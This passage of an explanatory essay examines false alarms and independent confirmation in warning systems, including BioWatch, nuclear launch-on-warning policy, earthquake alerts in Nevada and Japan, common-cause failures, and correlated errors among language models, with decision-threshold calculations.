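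GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015), a report from Congress's auditors, counts 149 such results from 2003 to 2014. Investigators linked none of them to an attack. The yearly number ranged from zero to 31.

All 149 BioWatch alarms involved tests for two bacteria, mostly the one that causes tularemia, a disease that can be fatal. The tularemia results came from harmless relatives of the bacterium that live naturally in the environment. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to find out how common these relatives were. This was a simple distribution shift, because the laboratories had begun testing city air with tools that nobody had tried on it before.

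The tests rarely went wrong. The Department of Homeland Security's *BioWatch* (2026) reports that the program now tests 235,000 filter samples a year. If the earlier years were similar, only about one sample in 19,000 gave a false result, but that still meant about 12 false alarms a year. Even if terrorists released one of these microbes every ten years and BioWatch always detected it, fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

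Local health officials seem to have reached much the same conclusion without the formula. *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reports that they decided to disregard alerts, sometimes after hours of tense discussion. Given these numbers, they were right not to treat a lone positive as an attack, although they could not have known that any particular alert was harmless.

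Homeland Security denied that the results were false positives, because the tests had found the genetic material they were designed to detect. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, replied that in practice they were false, since there had been no attack. Both sides were right about different claims. It may be 99 per cent certain that the DNA is on the filter but less than 1 per cent likely that someone has released a weapon, and officials have to respond to the second claim. In its 2026 description, the department now says that a detection does not mean a terrorist attack has occurred.

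BioWatch also shows that engineers can reduce false alarms without knowing how much sensitivity they have lost. In 2011 and 2012 the programme made its criterion for a positive stricter and adopted tests that could tell the dangerous bacteria from their relatives. There were no actionable results in 2013 or 2014. The stricter criterion limited how many times the test could copy the genetic material, which generally also makes a test less sensitive. GAO found that the department lacked reliable information on how well BioWatch would detect a real attack, partly because nobody can test it by releasing live anthrax in a city. The department says that independent tests have since shown the system to be highly sensitive. BioWatch is still in use, and in July 2026 FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026) offered $35 million to help run it.

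### Estimates of inadvertent nuclear war

If one country fires a missile because of a false alarm, the country it is aimed at faces a real attack. The chance that one side will make this mistake is therefore part of the other side's base rate of real attacks. Writers call a war that starts this way inadvertent nuclear war, and a few have tried to estimate how likely it is.

Barrett and colleagues use a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must happen together to produce a disaster. In the simplest route, a serious false alarm occurs, officers pass it up to the national leader, and the leader orders a launch. The yearly rate of inadvertent war by this route is the number of such alarms a year times the chance of each later step. If there were one alarm a year and each later step had a 10 per cent chance, inadvertent war would come once a century on average. The full model adds up the rates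 for several routes, including a terrorist nuclear explosion that one side mistakes for an attack by the other.

Most of the inputs are uncertain, so the model runs 10,000 times, each time with new values drawn from a range for each uncertain input. In one version of the model, leaders might launch on a false alarm at any time, and in the other they would do so only during a crisis.

| Yearly chance of inadvertent war | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
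|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Middle 90% of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The ranges are very wide. If the yearly chance of war stayed constant for a century, the total chance would be about 2 per cent at 0.02 per cent a year, and war would be almost certain at 7 per cent a year.

Much of this width comes from the leader's decision, the step with the least evidence. The paper's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) explains how the model handles it. No leader is known to have faced a false alarm this serious during a crisis, so the model treats every launch probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which gives an average of 50 per cent. For calm periods, it starts from the same assumption and updates it on one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, after which Russia did not launch. This lowers the average only to 33 per cent. With this method,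 the average after *n* cases without a launch is 1/(*n* + 2), so lowering it to 1 per cent would take 98 such cases.

Using such a flat range means assuming that leaders are quite likely to start a nuclear war over a false alarm, even though the range may look neutral. This assumption matters a lot to the results for crises. The model draws the chance of a US–Russian crisis from a range that averages about 2.7 per cent a year, so a 1 per cent yearly chance of inadvertent war in crises alone implies roughly one such war for every three crises. That seems too high, but the Cuban missile crisis is the only case that clearly counts, and one crisis without a war can't refute it.

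Other inputs could make the estimate too high or too low. The false-alarm counts come from 1977–83, and Barrett and colleagues assume that Russian systems behave like American ones. They think they have probably overestimated the chance of a crisis, but also warn that their model leaves out many ways the system could fail. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and general trends than to any single value.

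The engineer Martin Hellman had earlier put the risk of nuclear war from all causes at about 1 per cent a year, close to the 0.9 per cent median. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Hellman's figure includes deliberate war and is not independent of the median. Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of how often crises happen from his work.

The low end of the ranges is the least trustworthy, for the reason Ord and colleagues give. A result of 0.001 per cent a year is right only if the fault tree includes every important route to war. If there is a one in ten chance that it omits a route with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the estimate should be about ten times higher. The same omission would hardly change a result of 5 per cent.

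Comparisons between policies should depend less on the doubtful inputs, because many of them affect both sides of the comparison. In the model, for example, the median risk falls if both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because leaders have more time to recognise a false alarm. But the size of the benefit still depends on the assumption about when leaders might launch. The risk falls to a third if they might launch at any time, and to a tenth if they would launch only in a crisis.

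## Independent confirmation and shared faults

Designers can make a warning system's alarms more credible by requiring several sensors to agree. In the earlier example of a country that suffers one nuclear attack a century, an alarm multiplied the odds of an attack by 360, from 1 in 36,500 to about 1 in 100. If a second system with the same record reports an attack on the same day, and its errors are independent of the first system's, the odds rise 360-fold again, to about 3.5 to 1, or a 78 per cent chance. If the second system only repeats the first one's data, the odds stay at about 1 in 100.

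Independent confirmation is a second report from a source that does not share the first one's likely faults. Two sources may therefore be independent for one fault but not for another. A second satellite with a different viewing angle is a good check on false alarms caused by reflected sunlight, but it is no check on a mistake in a program that processes the data from both satellites.

### Infrared and radar

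The US military applies this idea to missile warning and calls it "dual phenomenology". The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes a rule requiring two different information sources to confirm an incoming ballistic missile before the United States launches a retaliatory strike. The main sources are infrared satellites and radars.

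Infrared sensors and radars have different weaknesses. The Moon returned strong radar echoes at Thule, but an infrared satellite would have detected no rocket exhaust. Radar would have shown no missiles in 1983, when sunlit clouds set off a false alarm from a Soviet satellite.

Sensors that use different physical principles still share some faults. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that a self-driving car's sensors can all perform worse under the same conditions. In missile warning, the clearest case is a harmless rocket. A satellite might detect the exhaust of a research rocket like the Norwegian one of 1995, and a radar might then track it. Their data would correctly show that a rocket was flying, but not its purpose.

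Sensors can also share the equipment that handles their data. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly censored 2011 manual from US Strategic Command, parts of which may have changed since. The same satellites and ground stations supplied both the nuclear warning network and a separate network that warned troops of shorter-range missiles. A fault in a shared ground station could therefore produce the same false report on both. The nuclear network also sent each report by two routes, a fast one and a slower one more likely to survive an attack. The receiving centre had to delete the second copy because one detection could otherwise have been mistaken for two.

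Some checks only look like confirmation. In peacetime, operators on the troop-warning network had to take two separate actions, such as pressing a button twice, to release a report. This prevents accidental reports, but it can't correct a misreading, because the same person takes both actions.

### The Nevada earthquake that did not happen

Just after 8 a.m. on 4 December 2025, people as far away as San Francisco received phone alerts for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The alerts came from ShakeAlert, an automatic system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for the West Coast. Its chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, explained in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) that the system needs data from at least four sensors, spaced about 20 km apart, before it sends an alert. This time it had data from five. Staff on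 watch recognised the mistake only after the alert had gone out.

Graff (2025) reports in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* that the false alert was ShakeAlert's first since it began issuing warnings in 2019. Five members of Congress asked the USGS why several stations would report shaking when there was none (Mullin, Swalwell et al., 2025).

In January, the USGS gave a preliminary explanation in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). Three stations had produced false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth had a faulty seismometer, and a fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise. Scientists who work with the system told Graff that a faulty power supply at one station had caused the communications fault, and that the software should have discarded the bad data.

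A simple calculation shows how much the shared fault mattered. Suppose each station has a 1 in 100 chance of a false reading in any ten-second period. If the errors are independent, five particular stations will all be wrong together once in 10 billion periods:

$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^5=\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

Now suppose three of the stations share a link that fails once in 10,000 periods and corrupts all three when it does. Only two more errors are needed:

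$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}$$

The shared link makes false alerts a hundred times as frequent. A year contains about 3.2 million ten-second periods, so the expected wait for a false alert falls from about 3,200 years to 32. Adding a sixth station behind the same link would not lengthen the wait, because the link would corrupt that station's data too.

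These rates are invented, and they may overstate how much of a coincidence the other two errors were. A broken seismometer can keep giving false readings until someone repairs it. If one was already broken when the link failed, only one more error was needed. In the example, that would happen about every four months while the seismometer stayed broken. The USGS also calls false triggers common at stations in busy places, though they are rarely strong enough to matter.

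The stations that detected nothing were also evidence that the alert was false. For a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake in the same region in December 2024, the system's automatic summary lists 31 stations in the final message (ShakeAlert, 2024). The summary for the false alert lists only five (ShakeAlert, 2025).

The USGS is changing how its software handles false triggers. In March 2026 its automatic detection system again reported several earthquakes of magnitude 3.2 to 3.8 that had not happened, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026), though this time no phone alarms sounded.

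### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when a single fault makes several supposedly separate sensors or channels fail together. The communications fault in Nevada caused one, as did the faulty chip that sent false missile counts to several command posts in 1980.

Engineers often describe the risk with a "beta factor", the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes affecting the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives a typical range of 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed backup equipment, and more where components share their surroundings, design or maintenance. If each sensor gives a false reading with probability *p*, and the beta factor is *β*, the chance that *n* sensors all give one is roughly

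$$\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^n$$

The first term covers shared faults, and the second covers separate faults that happen to coincide. With *p* at 1 in 100 and *β* at 5 per cent, the results are:

| Sensors that must agree | False agreement if errors are independent | False agreement if 5% of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2,000 |
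| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 2,000 |

A second sensor helps a lot, but shared faults then set a limit of 1 in 2,000 that adding similar sensors cannot improve. At that point, engineers gain more from a different kind of sensor or a separate communications line.

### Japan's false alerts

Japan has warned the public of earthquakes nationwide since October 2007, at first with about 1,000 seismometers. The Japan Meteorological Agency predicts the strength of shaking in about 200 areas. Its yearly score is the percentage of areas where the prediction was within one degree of the observed shaking on the Japanese intensity scale. Nishimae, Kodera and colleagues report in *Review of Earthquake Early Warning Operation in Japan* that the scores were high until the financial year of the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 2011, when the score fell to 28 per cent.

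Two problems caused most of the false warnings in the weeks after that earthquake. The program treated several simultaneous aftershocks as one large earthquake, and power cuts and broken lines had taken seismometers in the disaster area offline. The second problem was a common-cause failure, because the earthquake had caused both the cuts and the breaks. The agency improved the program and strengthened its network, and by the 2012 financial year the score had reached 79 per cent.

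On 8 August 2013, abnormal data from a single seabed seismometer led to a false warning across a very wide area, and trains stopped. The warning system's accuracy score for that year was 63 per cent. This score is only a rough guide to false alarms, because it also falls when the system underestimates a real earthquake, as happened around Tokyo in 2011.

The Japan Times mentions another false alarm in August 2016, when alerts predicted shaking of 7, the top of the Japanese scale. The article gives no cause, but lightning near a single seismograph is a likely one. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Limitations of the Earthquake Early Warning* warns that lightning, accidents or a device failure can cause a false warning when the system uses data from only one seismograph.

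In January 2018, a magnitude 4.4 earthquake struck off Ibaraki, on Japan's Pacific coast, at the same time as a magnitude 3.9 one in Toyama, on the other side of the country. The warning program treated them as a single earthquake of magnitude 6.4 and set off alarms across the Tokyo region. The seismometers were far apart and may all have been working correctly. The shared fault was in the program that combined their readings, so more seismometers alone would not have solved the problem.

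The agency had been working on this weakness. In 2015 it added 50 of its own seismometers and 15 in deep boreholes, and Nishimae and colleagues describe two new methods that it planned to introduce within a couple of years. One is better at separating simultaneous earthquakes. The other predicts shaking from shaking already measured nearby, without first locating the earthquake. This makes it a partly independent check, because an error in the location cannot affect it, but a faulty seismometer can still cause errors in both methods.

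### When two AI models agree

An officer who doubts a language model's report might ask a second model to check it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers a different company name weak evidence that the second model is independent. Companies train their models on overlapping public text, sometimes start from the same base model, and use the same tests. If a false claim is common in the shared text, several models may repeat it.

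Researchers measure shared faults between models by counting how often two models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so asking two of the best models may be a poor way to get a second opinion.

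Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this effect across 38 models and still found more shared errors than chance would produce. They also measured shared patterns in the models' writing by testing how well a compression program could shrink two responses together. Pairs of models with the least similar patterns had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Excess agreement barely varied with how much the responses differed in meaning.

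Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions and tested whether a majority vote among them would help. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. If models with these accuracies had made independent errors, the vote would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. Some of the shared errors came from the questions, a few of which relied on a document that the models did not have. A second model can't fix that kind of fault, because it would get the same question without the document.

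Majority voting helps a little when language models write programs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent, less than half the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. Changing the wording of the request made little difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, although part of that increase arose because more tests used such inputs. This overlap is a problem for warning systems, which most need independent confirmation in unusual cases.

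*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the most dramatic figure, but it is also the least reliable. Spiro had models from three companies forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. Spiro cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, which can make errors correlate even when the models share no false belief. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have a correlation of 1. The study also used old models, such as GPT-4o.

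A second model can still find errors that the first one missed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs that a model had written. Two reviews by that model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by it and one by a leading model from another company found 56.7 per cent. The mixed pair of reviews did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than its independence.

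Agreement between models is some evidence that they are right, but much weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent checks. New evidence is a better check. A second chatbot may misread a cargo manifest in the same way as the first, but a photograph of the cargo or a call to the port would not depend on how anyone read the manifest.

A program that merges every feed into one assessment creates a similar problem. Satellites, radars and intelligence reports may start out independent, but a fault in the program can distort the data from all of them, and two officers who read the result both depend on that program. If the assessment also omits its sources, they cannot tell whether three supporting reports came from three places or from one intercepted message. Officers need separate access to each feed, as SAC had in 1979.

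### What confirmation costs

Requiring agreement reduces false alarms, but it also causes more misses, because every sensor that must agree is another that can fail to detect a real event. Suppose each sensor gives a false reading once in 100 and misses 5 per cent of real events, all independently:

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms | Real events missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 5% |
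| Both of two sensors | 1 in 10,000 | 9.8% |
| All of three sensors | 1 in 1 million | 14.3% |
| Any two of three sensors | 3 in 10,000 | 0.7% |

The two-out-of-three rule produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer real events than a single sensor, but it requires two more sensors. A common-cause failure can easily defeat it, since one fault can trigger a false alarm by corrupting two of the sensors or hide a real event by disabling two.

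Confirmation also takes time. In Nevada, the false alert predicted that moderate shaking would reach Carson City in about 7 seconds and light shaking would reach Reno in about 12. If the system had waited ten seconds for data from more stations, it might have detected the error. But in a real earthquake, the same wait would have left Carson City with no warning and Reno with about 2 seconds. In the December 2024 earthquake, the first message went out after 16.3 seconds and gave Carson City about 2 seconds of warning, even without that added wait.

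Delays are longer where there are few sensors. For a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off the Californian coast that month, the system's first estimate came after 15 seconds and put the magnitude at only 5.6, according to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*. A false trigger at one station happened to keep the estimated location accurate, so a stricter filter might have made the location estimate worse.

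Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning of nuclear attack uses up much of the time that satellites provide. By the Cold War estimates given earlier, satellites could give at least 27 minutes' warning of an intercontinental missile and radars at least 15, so waiting for both could take about 12 minutes. Some areas may also lack a second source. Strategic Command's manual gave each type of sensor its top rating if it covered 75 per cent of the threat area, so a sensor with that rating could leave a quarter of the area uncovered.

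For shorter-range missiles, which leave less time, commanders in the field adopted a policy called "assured warning", according to Hayes. The policy prioritizes speed and allows more false reports. Troops mainly use these warnings to take cover, so a false one does far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch.

Operators can also lose real warnings by overreacting to a false one. After the Nevada alert, ShakeAlert's operators temporarily disconnected some of the state's stations from the system. Four months later, on 13 April 2026, a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck the same county. Infobae's *Sismo de 5.7 en Nevada* (2026) reports that ShakeAlert gave residents a few seconds to take shelter. If the operators had permanently excluded the Nevada stations, that warning might have come too late or not at all.

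## How sure to be before acting

How sure a person should be before acting on a warning depends on how the harm of acting on a false alarm compares with the harm of ignoring a real one. For example, a 1 per cent chance of an earthquake can be reason enough to stop a train, but even a 90 per cent chance of a missile attack may not justify firing back.

### The action threshold

Let *P* be the probability that the event is real, *F* the loss from acting on a false alarm, and *M* the loss from failing to act on a true one. Someone who acts makes a mistake only if the alarm is false, so the expected loss from acting is (1 − *P*) × *F*. Someone who does nothing makes a mistake only if the event is real, so the expected loss from doing nothing is *P* × *M*. The two are equal when

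$$P=\frac{F}{F+M}$$

The action threshold is the probability of real danger above which acting is the better choice. If stopping a train needlessly causes a loss of 1 and failing to stop it when there is danger causes a loss of 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Only the ratio of the losses matters, so people can use the rule without putting a monetary value on a derailment.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a disease they have not confirmed. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's medical version of the rule, which compares how patients fare with and without treatment. In this version, *M* is how much worse a sick patient does without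 the treatment than with it, so it excludes harm the treatment could not have prevented.

Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, tested different alert thresholds on 10 million simulated earthquakes. They assumed that the warning system had instant, perfect information about each earthquake's size and location. It still made mistakes, because the shaking at any one place often differs from the best prediction by a factor of two. For a user whose preventable damage would cost 100 times as much as the precaution, acting only when damage was more likely than not cut losses by 28 per cent. Acting whenever the probability of damage reached 5 per cent cut them by 80 per cent, although 79 per cent of the alerts were then false.

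The same policy would be ruinous for a nuclear power station. Minson and colleagues estimate that an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million, and they doubt that earthquake warnings are much use there.

The rule also assumes that *P* is right. According to the documentation for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, users can set a threshold directly from the costs if their model is calibrated and their data are representative. If a detector reports a 5 per cent chance of dangerous shaking when the true figure is 0.5 per cent, it will stop trains that should have kept running.

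### Why a nuclear launch needs near certainty

Carnegie Endowment (2019) sorts the possible outcomes of a missile warning by whether the attack is real and whether the president orders an immediate response. If the attack is not real and the president waits, the result is a close call. If the president launches on a false alarm, nobody can recall the missiles once the mistake is discovered. The loss, *F*, is that of starting a nuclear war, including the retaliation that would probably follow.

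*M* includes only what an immediate launch would save compared with waiting, which may be very little, because launching does not stop the warheads already on their way. Setting *M* equal to the destruction of one's own country would overstate it, making the two losses similar and putting the threshold near 50 per cent.

Suppose a mistaken launch would lead to 100 million deaths, while an immediate launch in a real attack would save 1 million people by destroying missiles the enemy had not yet fired. The probability that the attack is real must then exceed 100/101, or about 99 per cent, to justify launching. If launching would save only 100,000 people, the threshold is 99.9 per cent. If it would save nobody, no amount of evidence is enough, and if it would provoke the enemy into firing weapons held in reserve, launching is a mistake even when the attack is real.

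The figures in the earlier peacetime example are invented, but they show how much evidence a launch would need. An alarm from one warning system had about a 1 per cent chance of being true, and agreement between two independent systems raised this to 78 per cent. Agreement from a third system of the same quality would raise it to just over 99.9 per cent, but only if the three had no faults in common.

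### The case for launch on warning

The United States calls its version of launch on warning "launch under attack", and War on the Rocks dates its adoption to 1979. It began as a stopgap, according to *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024). The Pentagon had wanted to protect 200 new missiles by moving them among 5,000 shelters, but Nevada and Utah refused to host them. The Pentagon instead put 50 of the missiles in existing silos and planned to launch its silo-based missiles before an attack could reach them.

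The case for launching missiles on warning of an attack has three premises: an attack could destroy the missiles in their silos, the ability to retaliate deters an attack, and warning is reliable enough to act on.

The danger to the silos was smaller than American planners feared in the 1970s. Von Hippel writes that Soviet records show Soviet missiles were not accurate enough to attack the silos effectively even in 1991. Those records don't show what Russian missiles could do now, but destroying the silos would not disarm the United States. In *The Author Responds*, part of a later exchange, von Hippel (2024) points to 1,000 warheads on submarines at sea, which an attacker could not expect to find and destroy.

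Defenders of keeping missiles ready to launch reply that it still makes an attack less attractive. Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, argues that an enemy might use up thousands of warheads on silos whose missiles had already been launched. That does complicate an attack, but Von Hippel answers that anyone willing to accept retaliation from 1,000 submarine warheads is unlikely to be deterred by the missiles in silos.

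The Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* asks what difference it makes to deterrence whether retaliation comes in a minute, an hour or a day. Some defenders of ICBMs make much the same point. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, writes that the certainty of a response matters far more than its speed, and that American forces "can always wait". The Pentagon's 2022 policy review likewise said the United States keeps the ability to launch under attack but does not rely on it. These assurances make a mistaken launch seem less likely, but they also weaken the claim that deterrence needs a fast launch.

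The value of keeping an enemy guessing remains. Russia may have the same aim. Since 2020, its nuclear doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch as grounds for using nuclear weapons, and Podvig thinks this may be meant more to create uncertainty than to describe a preferred plan.

Deterrence can't add to *M* once missiles are in the air, because by then it has failed. Its value has to come from preventing attacks. Suppose the chance of a deliberate attack is 0.1 per cent a year, and the threat of an immediate launch prevents one attack in ten. The threat then prevents one war every 10,000 years. If a war by mistake would be equally bad, the policy does more good than harm only if it causes fewer than one mistaken launch every 10,000 years. With one serious false alarm a year, leaders would have to reject more than 9,999 of them out of every 10,000.

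The weakest part of the case is the claim that warning is reliable enough to act on. Costlow lists many safeguards, including locks, safety pins and the ability of each launch centre to block a launch. As von Hippel replies, these protect against unauthorised launches but would not stop a president who believed a false warning and gave a valid order. Podvig (2006) similarly argues in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that engineers can design a command system to recognise a stray order, but that after a convincing false warning everyone follows the same procedure as in a real attack.

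Defenders also point out that the United States requires confirmation from both satellites and radar, which removes many false alarms. But Podvig warns that American operators trust their system because of its good record, so they may be less likely to question a false warning that gets through. False alarms could therefore be rarer than in Russia, but each one could be more likely to end in a launch.

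A country with few submarines at sea might have a stronger case for launching on warning. But the Soviet Union, whose radars gave less warning than American ones, considered this in the late 1960s and decided to ride out an attack and then retaliate. Podvig explains that it expected enough missiles to survive. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would be left, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

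General George Lee Butler, the first head of US Strategic Command, gave another explanation for why the American policy has lasted. Planners had orders to destroy 80 per cent of an enemy's nuclear forces and could not promise this if the president waited, so they built a process that, in Butler's words, "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". If he is right, the policy has lasted more because of targeting requirements than because of deterrence.

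### The value of waiting

The threshold formula applies to a choice that someone must make immediately. When there is time to learn more, waiting can be better than acting even if the probability is already above the threshold.

Suppose sensors indicate a 10 per cent chance that a dam is about to fail. Evacuating the town below needlessly would mean a loss of 1, and failing to evacuate before a collapse would mean a loss of 20, so the threshold for evacuating is about 5 per cent. If the mayor had to decide now, the right choice would be to evacuate, with an expected loss of 0.9 (a 90 per cent chance of losing 1). But an engineer can find out for certain in an hour. If the dam is failing, the delay means that fewer people escape, which adds a loss of 2. Waiting therefore has an expected loss of 0.2 (a 10 per cent chance of losing 2) and is the better choice. If the loss from the delay were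 12, waiting would have an expected loss of 1.2, and the mayor should evacuate at once.

*Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (Li, Beck and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to closing a bridge. Each time new data arrive, a program compares the cost of closing the bridge now with the cost of keeping it open until the next reading, when the manager will know more, and then recalculates the threshold. The paper shows that this method does at least as well as any fixed threshold.

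An observer who receives evidence bit by bit also needs a rule for when to stop collecting it. The Psychonomic Society's *Shrinking boundaries during sequences of sequential sampling* explains one that Abraham Wald proposed in 1945. Each new observation raises or lowers a running total of the evidence, and the observer decides as soon as the total passes an upper or a lower limit.

Suppose that in a crisis an alarm leaves the odds of an attack even. Each radar sweep that detects missiles multiplies the odds by ten, and each empty sweep divides them by ten. An officer who wants to be 99.9 per cent sure of an attack, or 99 per cent sure that there is none, can stop after three detections in a row or two empty sweeps. A detection and an empty sweep cancel out, so if the results are mixed, the officer keeps watching until detections lead by three or empty sweeps lead by two. This works only if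 every sweep is new evidence. The Moon would have appeared in sweep after sweep at Thule, and an officer who counted each one separately would soon have been nearly certain of an attack.

Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, worked out how a deadline changes such a rule. The best policy is to stop as soon as continuing has a higher expected loss than deciding. As the deadline approaches, the upper and lower limits move closer together until they meet, so an observer should accept weaker evidence later on. In their model both kinds of mistake are equally bad, so the limits meet at 50 per cent.

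With unequal losses, the limits would meet at the action threshold, because at the last moment the only choice left is between acting and not acting. If the threshold for a launch is 99 per cent, officers facing a deadline may have to decide with less evidence than they want, but launching at 60 per cent would still be wrong.

A deadline is also no reason to decide early. In *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026) study tests in which an answer is equally useful at any time before a fixed deadline and worthless afterwards. In a standard case, where the measurements follow a bell curve, the best test gives its answer only at the deadline. The decision to launch a missile from a silo is much like this, since the missile is as usable 10 minutes before the warheads arrive as 20 minutes before.

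In most attacks Podvig considers, the United States would have confirmation from satellites and radar 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. War on the Rocks puts the launch sequence at five minutes or more, which would leave at most 15 to 20 minutes to check the warning, reach the president and decide. Russia might have confirmation only 10 to 17 minutes before impact. If its launch takes as long, that leaves five to 12 minutes.

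Military procedure may not allow officers to use all of this time. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), which campaigns against keeping missiles on high alert, says they have only three or four minutes to decide whether a warning is genuine. Von Hippel quotes Bruce Blair's claim that two crews were dismissed immediately because they took eight minutes to cancel false alarms instead of the required three. Blair is the only source for this claim, but a rule like this would punish officers for the extra checking that might expose a mistake.

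Earlier detection should not by itself make a country more willing to launch missiles. *Serve Now or Improve Later?* (2026), which deals with computer systems that prepare for sudden demand, shows that a longer warning lowers the certainty needed to act only if it makes early action more useful. A system that can recover quickly has less to gain from acting early. Similarly, a country under attack has less to gain from launching early if its submarines can retaliate later.

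### Reversible and irreversible steps

A reversible response has a small *F* and therefore a low threshold. If starting a bomber's engines needlessly does 1 unit of harm and losing the bomber on the ground would do 10,000, the threshold is about a 0.01 per cent chance that the attack is real. By this reckoning, Strategic Air Command was right to have crews start their engines in June 1980, even though it already doubted the warnings.

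The Soviet Union required more certainty to order a launch than to prepare for one. After an alarm, it would prepare the communication lines, a step Podvig calls a preliminary command, but it would wait for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch. The threshold for the preliminary command was not especially high, but the threshold for a launch was so high that the leaders might have treated even a single explosion as an accident. In the 1980s, engineers strengthened the missiles and silos so that a missile could still launch after a warhead had hit the silo next to it, which made waiting less risky.

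Even the preliminary command carried some risk, because it authorized at least one reserve command post to order a launch if the post detected explosions and had lost contact with the leadership. A false alarm followed by a breakdown in communications would have left fewer safeguards than usual against a launch.

A missile launch could be made partly reversible. American missiles on test flights carry explosive charges that can split the rocket open if it goes off course. Armed missiles don't carry them because an enemy might obtain the code that sets them off. Von Hippel thinks designers could make that risk tiny. But the charges work only while the rocket's motors are burning, so a president would have to discover the mistake within minutes of launch.

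The Council on Foreign Relations describes another proposal, "decide under attack", in which the president orders retaliation during the attack but tells the military not to carry it out until a set time. If no warheads land, the president can cancel the order. If any do, the order stands even if the president is dead. The missiles in silos might be lost, so the plan depends on submarines and other forces that survive.

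Reversible steps can be dangerous if the other side misreads them. Bombers taking off to escape an attack look much like bombers taking off to begin one. Suppose that starting the engines has a one in a million chance of leading to war, and the harm from war would be 100 million on the same scale. That adds 100 to *F*, which raises the threshold from 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent. An ordinary peacetime alarm would then barely justify the step.

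A false alarm can also create what looks like independent confirmation of itself. If one country reacts to the alarm by sending up its bombers, the other may put its own forces on alert. The first country's satellites and intelligence officers will then correctly detect that the enemy is preparing for war.

### Taking missiles off alert

The most direct way to gain time is to take missiles off alert, so that nobody can launch them within minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists has proposed doing this with a safety switch already in American silos, which is meant to prevent a launch while maintenance workers are inside (Common Dreams, 2015). A president who believed a false warning could not then fire those missiles before the mistake became obvious.

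Opponents deny there is a problem to solve. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* says the missiles are ready to respond to a president's order but are not close to launching by accident. That is a fair point about accidents, but it does not address the worry that a president could deliberately order a launch based on false information.

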